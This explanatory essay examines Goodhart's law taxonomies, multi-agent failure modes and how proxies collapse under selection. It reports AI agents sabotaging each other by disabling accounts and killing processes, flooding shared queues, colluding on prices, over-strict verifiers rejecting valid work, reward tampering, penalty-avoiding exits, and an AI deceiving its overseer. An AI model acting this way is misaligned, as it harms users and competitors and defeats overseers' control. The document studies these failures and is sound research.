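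Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behavior in AI agents. In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Asking more often is a sensible way to get a job accepted if nobody else does it. With no other means of coordinating, the agents all set up programs that asked up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

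Manheim's second mode is *coordination failure*, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In his model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and use their remaining funds to exploit what they win. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 units of money and want time on the same telescope. If both bid 10, each gets half the time and has 90 left for research. If both bid 60, each still gets half but has only 40 left. This can happen even if the laboratories care equally about each other's results. Manheim's real-life example is scientists who spend so much effort on winning grants that less research gets done. They have optimized too hard for their share of the funding, which is a proxy for research.

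Other coordination failures involve no such proxy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, separate *miscoordination* among agents with the same goal from *conflict* among agents with different goals. They trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which they gave as pulling over to the left. The two specialized models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training. The specialized models had learned their own rules correctly and had not optimized a bad measure.

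A designer can also give an agent the wrong goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on teams of language models, describes verifiers that put their own role of accepting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the team's purpose, and so reject results that already satisfy the task. Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial type by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, so this would count as adversarial, even though the verifier is trying to do its assigned job.

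Agents that are not hostile at first may also become hostile. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. The same conflicting instructions thus led to an attack, a negotiation, or one followed by the other, depending partly on the model.

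### Failures that need an opponent

In Manheim's other three modes, an opponent exploits a victim. In *adversarial misalignment*, the victim doesn't fully understand how the opponent can influence the system, and the opponent steers the system towards cases that the victim judges badly. In one of Manheim's models, the opponent knows how noisy each measurement is. The official in the earlier example compares health treatments using a mixture of precise and noisy trials. An opponent who wanted the official to choose poor treatments could put forward only treatments with impressive results from noisy trials, without faking any results.

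Manheim's example from business is the energy company Enron. Some electricity markets use a known formula to set prices and decide which plants should run. A company that owns plants or power lines can time its maintenance so that the formula produces favorable prices for it. The formula works as intended, but its designers did not allow for a participant timing its maintenance this way.

*Input spoofing and filtering* corrupts the evidence the victim learns from. Spoofing adds false evidence, such as fake reviews, and filtering hides true evidence. Suppose five diners would give a restaurant 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 stars, an average of 3.4. If the owner persuades the last two not to post reviews, the average rises to about 4.7 without any false reviews. This mode can be hard to distinguish from the previous one. A trader who makes real trades to start a misleading price movement commits adversarial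 misalignment in Manheim's scheme, while one who places orders and quickly cancels them is spoofing.

Newer AI models are better at noticing false evidence. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could in principle identify the liar from contradictions between overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Repeated attempts to mislead may matter more than any single lie. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) reports a simulation of New York in which hostile agents tried to divert others from their routes. Repeated steering was their most damaging tactic, and their targets succeeded in only 39.8% of those episodes.

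In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls systems the victim depends on. It might rewrite the victim's reward, change the labels in its training data, or intercept and replace its output. Interception would do just as much damage if the victim's proxy were perfect and barely optimized. It is sabotage, and it counts as a Goodhart failure only if optimizing a proxy contributes to the damage.

These three modes are hard to distinguish. Manheim's earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, gives the Campbell's law model as an example of goal co-option, but the published paper puts it under adversarial misalignment. A commenter on Manheim's post *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* thought that spoofing, filtering and goal co-option were special cases of adversarial misalignment. One way to handle such overlaps is to allow several labels for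 each case, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does because causes often interact.

### Gaming a rule and improving under it

An agent who responds to a proxy does not always damage it. A pupil who wants a good mark may study rather than cheat. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a regulator can get agents to choose the kind of effort that studying represents.

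In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating on it adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds only 2. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3, so a pupil who cares only about the grade will study.

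Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. Ten hours of studying would earn 20 points on each piece of work. Four hours of cheating and four of copying would earn the same scores and leave two hours free. The pupil can then do better by not studying, whatever weights the teacher chooses. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the scores will make studying the best choice, even when extra effort brings diminishing returns. More complicated grading rules can't succeed where weighted sums fail, as long as higher scores never lower the grade.

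The pupil's character is the same in every version of the example. The weights and the ease of cheating determine whether the result is a cobra effect, and the teacher controls at least the weights. But the model assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each score.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by whether a change in behaviour advances the goal. Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, they improve. If good engineers tend to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the applicants are gaming the proxy. The company would see the same rise in contributions either way. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably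 produces improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

A rule can even encourage improvement by rewarding something that has no effect on the goal. In one of their examples, practice causes ability and ability causes a test score, with some noise at each step. The regulator rewards only the score. Applicants can raise their scores directly by learning tricks, and practice makes the tricks easier to learn. Let *p* be the extra practice and *s* the total rise in the score, and suppose the two together take 0.625*p*² − 0.75*ps* + 0.625*s*² units of effort. An applicant who maximizes *s* minus this effort chooses *p* = 0.75 and *s* = 1.25. If each unit of practice adds one unit of ability, ability rises by 0.75.

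This rule encourages improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition, because average ability goes up. But in serving the goal, the agents also make the proxy less accurate. Their scores rise by 0.5 more than their ability does, so a regulator who takes scores at face value will now overestimate everyone by an extra half a unit.

Within one population, some people may improve while others game the measure. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, a 2025 paper, models a choice between improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. In every equilibrium of the model, people close to the decision threshold, like the player who is an inch too short for the scout, choose manipulation.

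### Are these just single-agent failures with more people?

Manheim attributes all five modes to models that do not fully account for other agents' behaviour. He says that one can understand the modes through the ways such models fail, which he lists as regressional, extremal and causal. On this view, a multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure that other agents have brought about through conflicting goals or poor coordination.

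The gardeners and the recruitment agency fit this view well. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Four copies of a language model acted as electricity users who shared a renewable reserve, could not communicate, and each wanted to keep their own supply going. The agents preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, they drew the reserve down so far that they reduced their own later supply. This happened with models from all three families tested (GPT, Gemini and Grok).

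Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly self-interested users in the same position would sustain the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future. The agents behaved like users who gave the future too little weight. A single agent with a private reserve could make that mistake too, even though the failure looks like one that only a group could have.

Overfishing is harder to reduce in this way. The reader who commented on Manheim's post pointed out that it would still occur if everyone knew exactly what would happen. A boat owner keeps all of any extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, and so still has an incentive to take too much. This is a case of poor coordination, but no agent has made a regressional, extremal or causal mistake.

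Agents can also cause trouble by coordinating well. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs sell goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This is a failure for anyone who relied on competition to keep prices down, and Hammond and colleagues list it separately as *collusion*. Manheim's definition does not count it as a failure for the sellers, because they did not harm themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts that over-optimization explains some, but not all, of the dangers of interacting agents.

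Ordinary failures in teams of AI agents also suggest that some problems require more than one agent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes an analysis of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, in which annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from specification and system design, such as ambiguous roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. Few of these are necessarily Goodhart failures, but conflicting assumptions about who is doing what require at least two agents, while an ambiguous instruction can cause problems for just one.

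## Are the four types mutually exclusive?

The four types are not mutually exclusive, because they sort failures by two different properties. Regressional, extremal and causal failures are defined by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, while adversarial failures are defined by who breaks it. Manheim and Garrabrant write that in adversarial cases other agents create failures "following any of the earlier paradigms", so an adversarial failure always belongs to another type as well. The other three types are easier to tell apart, but some of the borders between them depend on how one describes the case.

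### Who acts, and how

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions imply a grid, though they don't draw one. One axis is who acts, the regulator or another agent, and the other is whether they select or intervene. Selection can lead to regressional or extremal failures, and intervention can lead to causal ones.

Suppose a library wants to keep the books its readers enjoy, and judges each book by how many times it was borrowed in the past year. A publisher wants the library to buy more of its books, good or bad.

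| How | The library acts | The publisher acts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection (regressional) | It keeps the most-borrowed books, some of which had a lucky year | It recommends those of its weak books that had a lucky year |
| Selection (extremal) | It keeps the books with the very highest counts, which are so thin that readers return them the same day | It recommends only its thinnest books |
| Intervention (causal) | It halves the loan period, so readers have to borrow the same book twice | It has its staff borrow its books again and again |

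The four names cover the grid's six cells unevenly. The three cells on the library's side each have their own name, but all three in the last column, on the publisher's side, are called adversarial.

The adversarial type overlaps with the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant class the normal cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, while the non-causal cobra effect causes extremal failures or makes regressional ones worse. Adversarial misalignment can occur through regressional, extremal or causal mechanisms.

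It also isn't always clear which of the two actors caused a failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's short definitions, a failure is causal if an action by the regulator causes the collapse, and adversarial if an agent with different goals causes it. If people really had bred cobras for a reward, both definitions would apply, because the harm would have required both the reward and the breeders. Manheim and Garrabrant avoid the overlap by saying that a regulator who relies on incentives does not act, but offering a reward changes the system just as halving a loan period does.

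It can also be unclear whether a second agent is involved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model in training actively manipulates the proxy, and that its own experiments probably don't capture this because the models were not capable enough to carry out adversarial strategies. A weak model that pads its answers because training happened to reward padding could produce the same answers and scores as a stronger model that pads them as a deliberate strategy.

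A regulator can even select an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large and varied enough set of options is bound to include some that behave adversarially. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, someone searches for a plan to get to Mars and finds one that involves building a superintelligent AI, which gets them there but also kills them. This failure is adversarial even though the person only selected a plan.

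### Garrabrant's two tests

Garrabrant's post includes two ways to tell the types apart. Causal failures disappear if the regulator only samples cases with high proxy values rather than causing them. Extremal failures disappear if the proxy and the goal follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which the average of one is a linear function of the other and the scatter around the line is constant. Regressional failures remain in both situations. Garrabrant gives no corresponding test for adversarial failures.

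The sampling test works well on the library. If the library goes back to the old loan period and only chooses among its books, the doubled counts disappear, but the lucky years, the thin books and the loans to the publisher's staff remain. The staff loans remain because the library was not responsible for them. To identify their mechanism, we have to apply the test again, to the publisher. If the publisher could only recommend books, the staff loans would disappear too, so they are a causal failure produced by another agent.

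Garrabrant also uses the test to identify when causal failures can't occur. Suppose a developer has several finished algorithms and keeps the one that does best on some test inputs. The choice doesn't change how any of the algorithms performs, so the developer doesn't need to worry about causal Goodhart.

The test is harder to apply when the options are plans. Suppose the librarian predicts the number of loans under every policy the library could adopt and picks the policy with the highest number. This looks like selection. If the winning policy is to halve the loan period, one could call the failure extremal, because that policy is very different from the ordinary ones from which the librarian learned that loans correlate with enjoyment. One could also call it causal, because carrying out the policy raises loans without making the books any better.

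If selection means choosing among options that already exist, the failure is causal, because the extra loans don't exist until the library adopts the policy. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, the regulator chooses among possible states of the whole system, and those states may not exist yet.

The AI system that takes control of its own reward, mentioned in the first section, is ambiguous in the same way, since both "extremal" and "causal" accurately describe the same event. Demski and Garrabrant call it extremal because typical actions leave the source of the reward alone, while the highest-scoring ones tend to be outliers that tamper with it. They also call it causal because the system's intervention breaks the correlation between reward and good behaviour.

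Causal and regressional failures can also look alike to an observer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and predicts that the two will behave similarly in its experiments. Its example is a reward model that favours long answers.

Suppose, for example, that length and quality each equal informativeness plus an independent error, and that informativeness and both errors are normal with a variance of 1. Selecting an answer that is 2 units longer than average, from those a model already writes, improves quality by 1 unit on average, which is half the gain in the proxy. If training instead makes the model pad every answer by 2 units, quality does not improve.

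Someone who saw only the scores and the resulting quality could blame either shortfall on noise. They could check this by testing whether long answers from the model before training are better. The paper says that *selecting* on length fails to raise quality, but in this example it does raise quality, as Garrabrant's test implies, and only padding fails to raise it at all.

### Where regressional ends and extremal begins

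The border between regressional and extremal failures is less clear than the sampling test, because a simplified proxy can produce errors that look just like noise.

Suppose a café owner is choosing among existing lemonade recipes. Let *x* be the number of spoonfuls of sugar per glass, and let customers' enjoyment be G = *x* − 0.1*x*². The owner has data only on recipes spread evenly between 0 and 2 spoonfuls, and fits a straight line to them. On that range, the best straight-line approximation to *x*² is 2*x* − 2/3. Substituting this into the formula for G gives the proxy:

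M = *x* − 0.1(2*x* − 2/3) ≈ 0.8*x* + 0.07.

| Spoonfuls (*x*) | Proxy (M) | Goal (G) | Discrepancy (M − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 2.50 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 0.00 | 8.07 |

Between 0 and 2 spoonfuls, the typical error is only 0.03, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.998. Real customers' ratings would also vary at random. If their standard deviation were 0.3, the owner would need about 400 ratings before the estimated curvature was twice its standard error. An owner with 50 ratings could reasonably treat the whole misfit as noise. But the line predicts that a recipe with 10 spoonfuls would be the best by far, when customers would get no enjoyment from it.

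The failure at 10 spoonfuls is extremal, like the wine grower's at high temperatures. It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition of regressional Goodhart, which is that selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Choosing the recipe with the highest M selects for a large M − G. But the case doesn't fit the mathematical model that goes with the definition, in which the difference is independent noise.

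The small error at 2 spoonfuls is harder to classify. Demski and Garrabrant's comparison with interpolation and extrapolation would make it regressional, because the recipe is within the range of the data. Garrabrant's test would make it extremal, because the error comes from a curve, and a multivariate normal distribution has no such curve. If we made the lemonade again and collected new ratings, the random errors would change but the misfit would still be 0.07, which suggests that it isn't noise.

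The discrepancy also grows smoothly as *x* passes 2, because it is 0.1(*x* − 1)² − 0.03 throughout. The only change at 2 is that the owner's data ends. If the owner had tried recipes from 0 to 10 spoonfuls, the best straight line would have been flat, because enjoyment rises until *x* is 5 and then falls by the same amount. M would then be the same for every recipe, so it would have no relationship with enjoyment to lose. Whether an extremal failure occurs therefore depends on the data the regulator happened to have, as well as on the shape of the curve.

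Garrabrant's test also has trouble with pure noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed noise can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. This reversal disappears when all the variables are normally distributed, so the test would classify it as extremal, even though noise alone produces it.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* itself seems to place overfitting, in which a machine-learning system learns accidental features of its training data, under both extremal and regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant writes that many cases of overfitting are extremal. But as a remedy for regressional Goodhart, he recommends using a second proxy with independent errors to estimate the true value, and says developers do this when they set aside some data for testing. Developers set data aside largely to detect overfitting.

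### "Regressional Goodhart" and Goodhart's law

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019), the forum user grue_slinky made the more basic objection that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose seven-foot basketball players are better on average than shorter ones, and there are no causal, extremal or adversarial effects. A scout who selects by height won't find the best player. But height was an imperfect measure before the scout used it, and it is no worse among tall players. On this view, neither Strathern's wording of the law nor Goodhart's applies, because the measure is as good as it was before and the regularity has not collapsed.

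The post mentions in passing that the correlation usually does fall among high scorers, but says Garrabrant probably did not have this in mind. If a weaker correlation counts as damage, as with the employer's test scores, this fall is enough to keep the regressional type. The disagreement is therefore about how to define a Goodhart failure, which facts about basketball cannot settle.

grue_slinky suggests two broader definitions. One would count any frequent failure to optimize a goal through an imperfect but correlated proxy. The other, which the post prefers, would count only failures beyond the "irreducible error" that comes from the imperfect correlation. The preferred definition fits the ordinary sense that Goodhart's law is about something unexpected going wrong. It would also help with the lemonade, since an error of 0.07 is about what the owner should expect from the line, and an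 error of 8.07 is not.

However, this definition would still leave some regressional failures. The official with the precise and noisy health trials could choose better treatments from the same data by adjusting for noise, so some of the loss is reducible. grue_slinky also accepts that people may be surprised by how often the top scorers on one measure aren't the best on another, even when the measures are highly correlated, and would find the regressional type sensible if it meant only these surprising cases.

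### Objections to the adversarial type, and Manheim's reply

The same post argues that the adversarial type is much broader than the others, and tentatively suggests ways to divide it. One is to separate rewards that peak in the wrong place from rewards that peak in the right place but push people the wrong way before they get there. Its example of the second kind is a tax of 10% on incomes up to a limit and 15% on incomes above it. If the limit is 50,000 and the higher rate applies to the whole income, someone who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, while someone who earns 51,000 keeps only 43,350.

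In another example, a programmer was training an AI agent to cross a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty. The agent learned to leave immediately, because a score of zero was better than the negative score it risked by staying. These examples concern the shape of the incentive, which is distinct from both the actor and the mechanism.

The post also asks whether an AI system that deceives its overseer belongs in the same group as executives who inflated their companies' reported earnings to get bonuses. On the grid it does, because both are agents that intervene on the measure without advancing the regulator's goal. Only a classification by some other property, such as how much control the agent has over the reporting, would separate them.

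grue_slinky's last objection is that the types use different vocabularies. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical ideas, while adversarial Goodhart is about agents, which makes it hard to prove that the types are exclusive or that they cover everything. grue_slinky had mostly given up this objection by the time of the post, on the grounds that nobody could realistically do better. Majka and El-Mhamdi later made a related point, that the 2018 paper separates cases but does not fully formalize the problem.

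The vocabulary objection deserved more weight. Recording the actor and the mechanism separately would remove much of the difficulty, because "another agent" and "extremal" would no longer be alternatives. The mechanisms would still need clearer boundaries.

Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had clearly described the adversarial type as less well understood than the others and in need of more work. He had left adversarial failures out of *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* for the same reason. He also repeated his view that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures that other agents bring about. He agreed that many of them arise when one party delegates to another, but said that others are tragedies of the commons or involve one agent directly corrupting another.

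This reply is largely a concession that the adversarial type is not a fourth mechanism. If another agent's goals cause a regressional, extremal or causal failure, "adversarial" describes the source of the failure, and we still have to identify which of the three it was. Overfishing may be an exception, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Manheim did not directly defend calling regressional failures a form of Goodhart's law. He said the 2018 paper explained the connection with diverging tails more clearly, and that his newer posts on selection and control might clarify the difference between regressional and extremal failures.

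### Parts of a case

It is more accurate to apply the types to parts of a case than to whole cases. Suppose the library keeps any book with at least 55 loans a year, and one book has 60. A book that readers enjoy this much would normally have 30, but luck added 10, the book's thinness added 12, and the publisher's staff added 8. Without any one of these additions, the book would have had at most 52 loans and the library would not have kept it. The failure is therefore regressional, extremal and causal, and it is also adversarial because the publisher was responsible for the staff loans.

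Someone assigning this book a single type might go by the largest addition, the only dishonest one, or the one easiest to prevent, but each rule gives a different answer or leaves room for argument. Listing all the parts avoids having to choose. How often real failures combine several mechanisms is an empirical question. grue_slinky proposed sorting published examples into the four types to test the taxonomy or find better categories.

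The parts can't always be added up so neatly, because one mechanism can make another worse. Garrabrant notes that an adversary may exploit extremal Goodhart, since manipulating a few cases with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating all of them. If the library kept only its most-borrowed book, the publisher could concentrate all its staff's loans on one title. A stricter cutoff would then increase both the reward for manipulation and the share of the winning count due to luck and thinness.

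## Does the proxy merely stop helping, or does the goal collapse?

Luck, thin books and staff loans can all inflate a library's loan counts, but the library can't predict from these causes how bad its collection will get if it selects harder on those counts. The collection might just stop improving, or it might become worse than one picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant say over-optimization reaches a point where more of it is "ineffective or harmful", but they don't separate the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi later revised the categories, and "weak" and "strong" mean different things in the two papers.

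### Correlation among the selected options

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a regulator who keeps the fraction α of options that score highest on the proxy M, and calculate the correlation between M and the goal G within that group as α shrinks. If the correlation approaches zero, they call the result *weak* Goodhart. If it becomes negative, they call it *strong*. They define *infinite* Goodhart by the group's average G instead of the correlation, and that average falls without limit as α shrinks.

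In most of their results, the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and the outcome depends on how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a radio station picks songs by a popularity score. A song's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its score is its quality plus luck. To reach a score of 2, a song of quality 1 needs one unit of luck and a song of quality 0 needs two. The station therefore favours good songs only to the extent that two units of luck are rarer than one.

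If luck follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, each extra unit of luck makes a song about 22,000 times rarer, however much luck it already has. Raising the required score from 2 to 3 therefore doesn't change the ratio of good to bad songs. The average quality of the chosen songs reaches 0.90 when the station keeps the top 10%, and stays there as the station becomes stricter. Within that top 10%, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero, so this is weak Goodhart in the correlation sense.

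With normally distributed luck, each extra unit is less likely than the last, so a higher required score favours good songs more and more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal is also normally distributed, the correlation still falls to zero, but very slowly. For the employer's test scores, it falls from 0.30 among the top 1% to 0.19 among the top one in a million. Average ability rises from 1.9 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean over the same range, so a regulator who watched only the correlation might stop much too early.

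Heavy-tailed luck has the opposite effect. Suppose every song has at least 0.1 units of luck, and the chance of having more than *x* units follows a power law, (0.1/*x*)⁴. Every song of quality 1 reaches a score of 1.1, but only one in 14,641 songs of quality 0 does. If the station requires a score of 10, a song of quality 1 is only 1.5 times as likely to qualify as a song of quality 0. At 100, it is only 1.04 times as likely, so picking songs by score is barely better than picking at random.

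| Songs kept | Correlation of score and quality among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Top 4% | −0.29 | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | −0.28 | 0.93 |
| Top 0.01% | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Top one in a million | −0.06 | 0.60 |

Average quality peaks at about 0.95 and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for all songs. It can't fall below 0.5, because luck is independent of quality. A better song always needs less luck to reach the required score, so it is never less likely to be selected than a worse one. At most, extreme selection makes this advantage negligible.

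The correlation becomes negative because, among the songs that get in, the worst tend to have the highest scores. They need the most luck, and when luck is heavy-tailed, songs that need more of it tend to overshoot the required score by more. In this example, a song that gets in has, on average, a third more luck than it needed. At a required score of 2, the songs of quality 1 that get in average 2.33, and those of quality 0 average 2.67.

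The correlation is still a poor guide to when the station should stop tightening its selection. It is already negative among the top 8%, even though tightening to 4% would improve the songs slightly. Among the top one in a million, most of the gain has gone, but the correlation is close to zero again, which looks like a weak failure.

### A rule for when to stop

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options, the regulator should not keep a smaller fraction than

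α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

This limit also equals the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. A correlation of 0.9 gives a limit of about 48%, which they report as 49%, so the regulator should reject only the worse half. A correlation of 0.99 lowers the limit to 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about could reach.

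The rule is very rough. For the songs, where the correlation is 0.987, it puts the stopping point at the top 16%, which would give an average quality of 0.91. The best possible average is 0.95, at about the top 4%. Part of the difference comes from an error in the derivation, which uses a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly from 0 to 1. The correct variance is 1/12.

The rule can also be far too cautious when the goal itself has a heavy tail. When both goal and discrepancy follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, extreme scores are usually due to extremely good options, and the correlation among the selected options approaches 1. The correlation eventually becomes negative if the discrepancy has the thicker tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples of this second case, following the rule would mean stopping at the top 0.4%, but strong Goodhart began only at about the top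 one in four million.

### Where the goal ends up

Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the correlation as only a first check, and also look at the average goal among options whose proxy exceeds a threshold. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- *No Goodhart*: the correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation approaches zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
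- *Weak*: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the average goal approaches its minimum.

The formal definitions overlap. With a normal goal and normal error, the correlation is positive at every threshold but approaches zero as the threshold rises, so the case counts as both "no Goodhart" and "benign". A goal that falls to its minimum also stays short of its maximum, so every strong case is also weak. One could fix this by requiring the correlation in "no Goodhart" cases to stay above a fixed positive number, and by excluding strong cases from the weak category.

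The songs with heavy-tailed luck are a strong failure by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative. By the 2025 definition they are a weak failure, because average quality ends at 0.5, halfway between its minimum and its maximum. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this kind of case as weak in their summary of earlier results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* includes both a negative correlation and a falling average goal in its definition of the strong regime, but between the top 8% and the top 4% of songs, the correlation is negative and average quality does not fall.

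"Catastrophic" has two meanings in this literature. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use it when the goal returns to its average value. They prove that this happens with a broad class of independent heavy-tailed errors, provided the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses it when the goal falls without limit, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call infinite Goodhart.

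Whether a return to the average is harmless depends on what the regulator was doing before. A station that used to play random songs loses nothing, but one whose presenters used to pick songs averaging 0.8 would be much worse off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares outcomes with the present level of performance. In its model, a sufficiently capable AI system that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail, but one with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the present level.

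### When the error depends on the goal

Selection is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as random choice if the error depends on the goal. Suppose half the restaurants in a city are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). A guide gives each a score equal to its quality plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. The error's standard deviation is 1 for good restaurants and 3 for bad ones, perhaps because the bad ones are less consistent.

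A diner who picks from the top two-thirds by score has a 63% chance of a good meal, compared with 50% from choosing at random. The chance falls below 40% for the top fifth. For the top 2%, it is less than one in a thousand, because almost all the very high scores come from bad restaurants on an exceptional night. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for bounded goals. If errors are normal, and so not heavy-tailed, but their spread depends on the goal, extreme selection leads to whichever goal value has the largest spread.

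El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite case works similarly, with goal values that can be arbitrarily bad. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is thicker where the goal value is worse. Very high proxy values then come mostly from very bad options, and the average goal value falls without limit.

Dependence doesn't always do so much damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a formula for a goal and discrepancy that are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have larger errors. At a high threshold *m*, the average goal is approximately

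*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the average goal is about 0.8 times the threshold, the same as the regressional formula gives. If *c* = 1, the ratio falls to 0.71, because the discrepancy makes up more of each high score. If *c* = −1.5, it rises to 1.25, because the proxy understates the best options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that *a* is greater than *b*. This makes *a* + *c* positive, so the proxy and goal are positively correlated. The average goal then rises in proportion to the threshold whatever the covariance, which is benign Goodhart by their definition.

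They also study a case where the error depends on the goal and has a heavy tail. The goal is exponential with an average of 1, and options with goals close to zero tend to have enormous errors. The average goal among options above a threshold *m* is approximately (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* now means a lighter error tail. With η = 1 and *m* = 10, the average goal is about 0.01 if *b* = 3 and 0.001 if *b* = 4. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the song example.

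This happens because the comparison uses the same threshold for both cases. The share of options above the threshold is also approximately (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), so a threshold of 10 keeps about 1% of options when *b* = 3 but only 0.1% when *b* = 4. A regulator who keeps the top 1% ends up with an average goal of about 0.01 in either case, so the lighter tail does no extra harm if the regulator is equally selective.

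| Case | Average goal under extreme selection | By correlation (2024) | By average goal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Songs, exponential luck | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Songs, heavy-tailed luck | Peaks, then returns to the overall average | Strong | Weak |
| Restaurants, less consistent if bad | Peaks, then falls to the minimum | Strong | Strong |

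### Is collapse the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. People can't specify mathematically what they want, so they can't measure the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. That discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores. The paper concludes that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and should set a limit on optimization.

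But a tail may be light even if we don't know how heavy it is. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to large samples of text, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They take this as evidence that the errors are light-tailed too. But they also think the errors probably depend on the goal, and the restaurant example shows that light tails are no protection in that case.

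Gui and colleagues directly checked whether the highest-scoring answers were correct, using public data in which a language model had written 32 answers to each question. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six of these, all in code generation, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. Failure at these levels of selection therefore seems uncommon and concentrated in one kind of task.

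But choosing the best of 32 answers is mild selection, and Gui and colleagues show how little it can reveal about stronger selection. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for the top 0.01% of its scores. That defect can change the average result by at most 1% of the goal's range when someone picks the best of 100 answers, but by up to 63% when they pick the best of 10,000. The example supports the claim that developers can't find the breaking point by testing at lower levels of optimization, but not the claim that strong Goodhart is the default.

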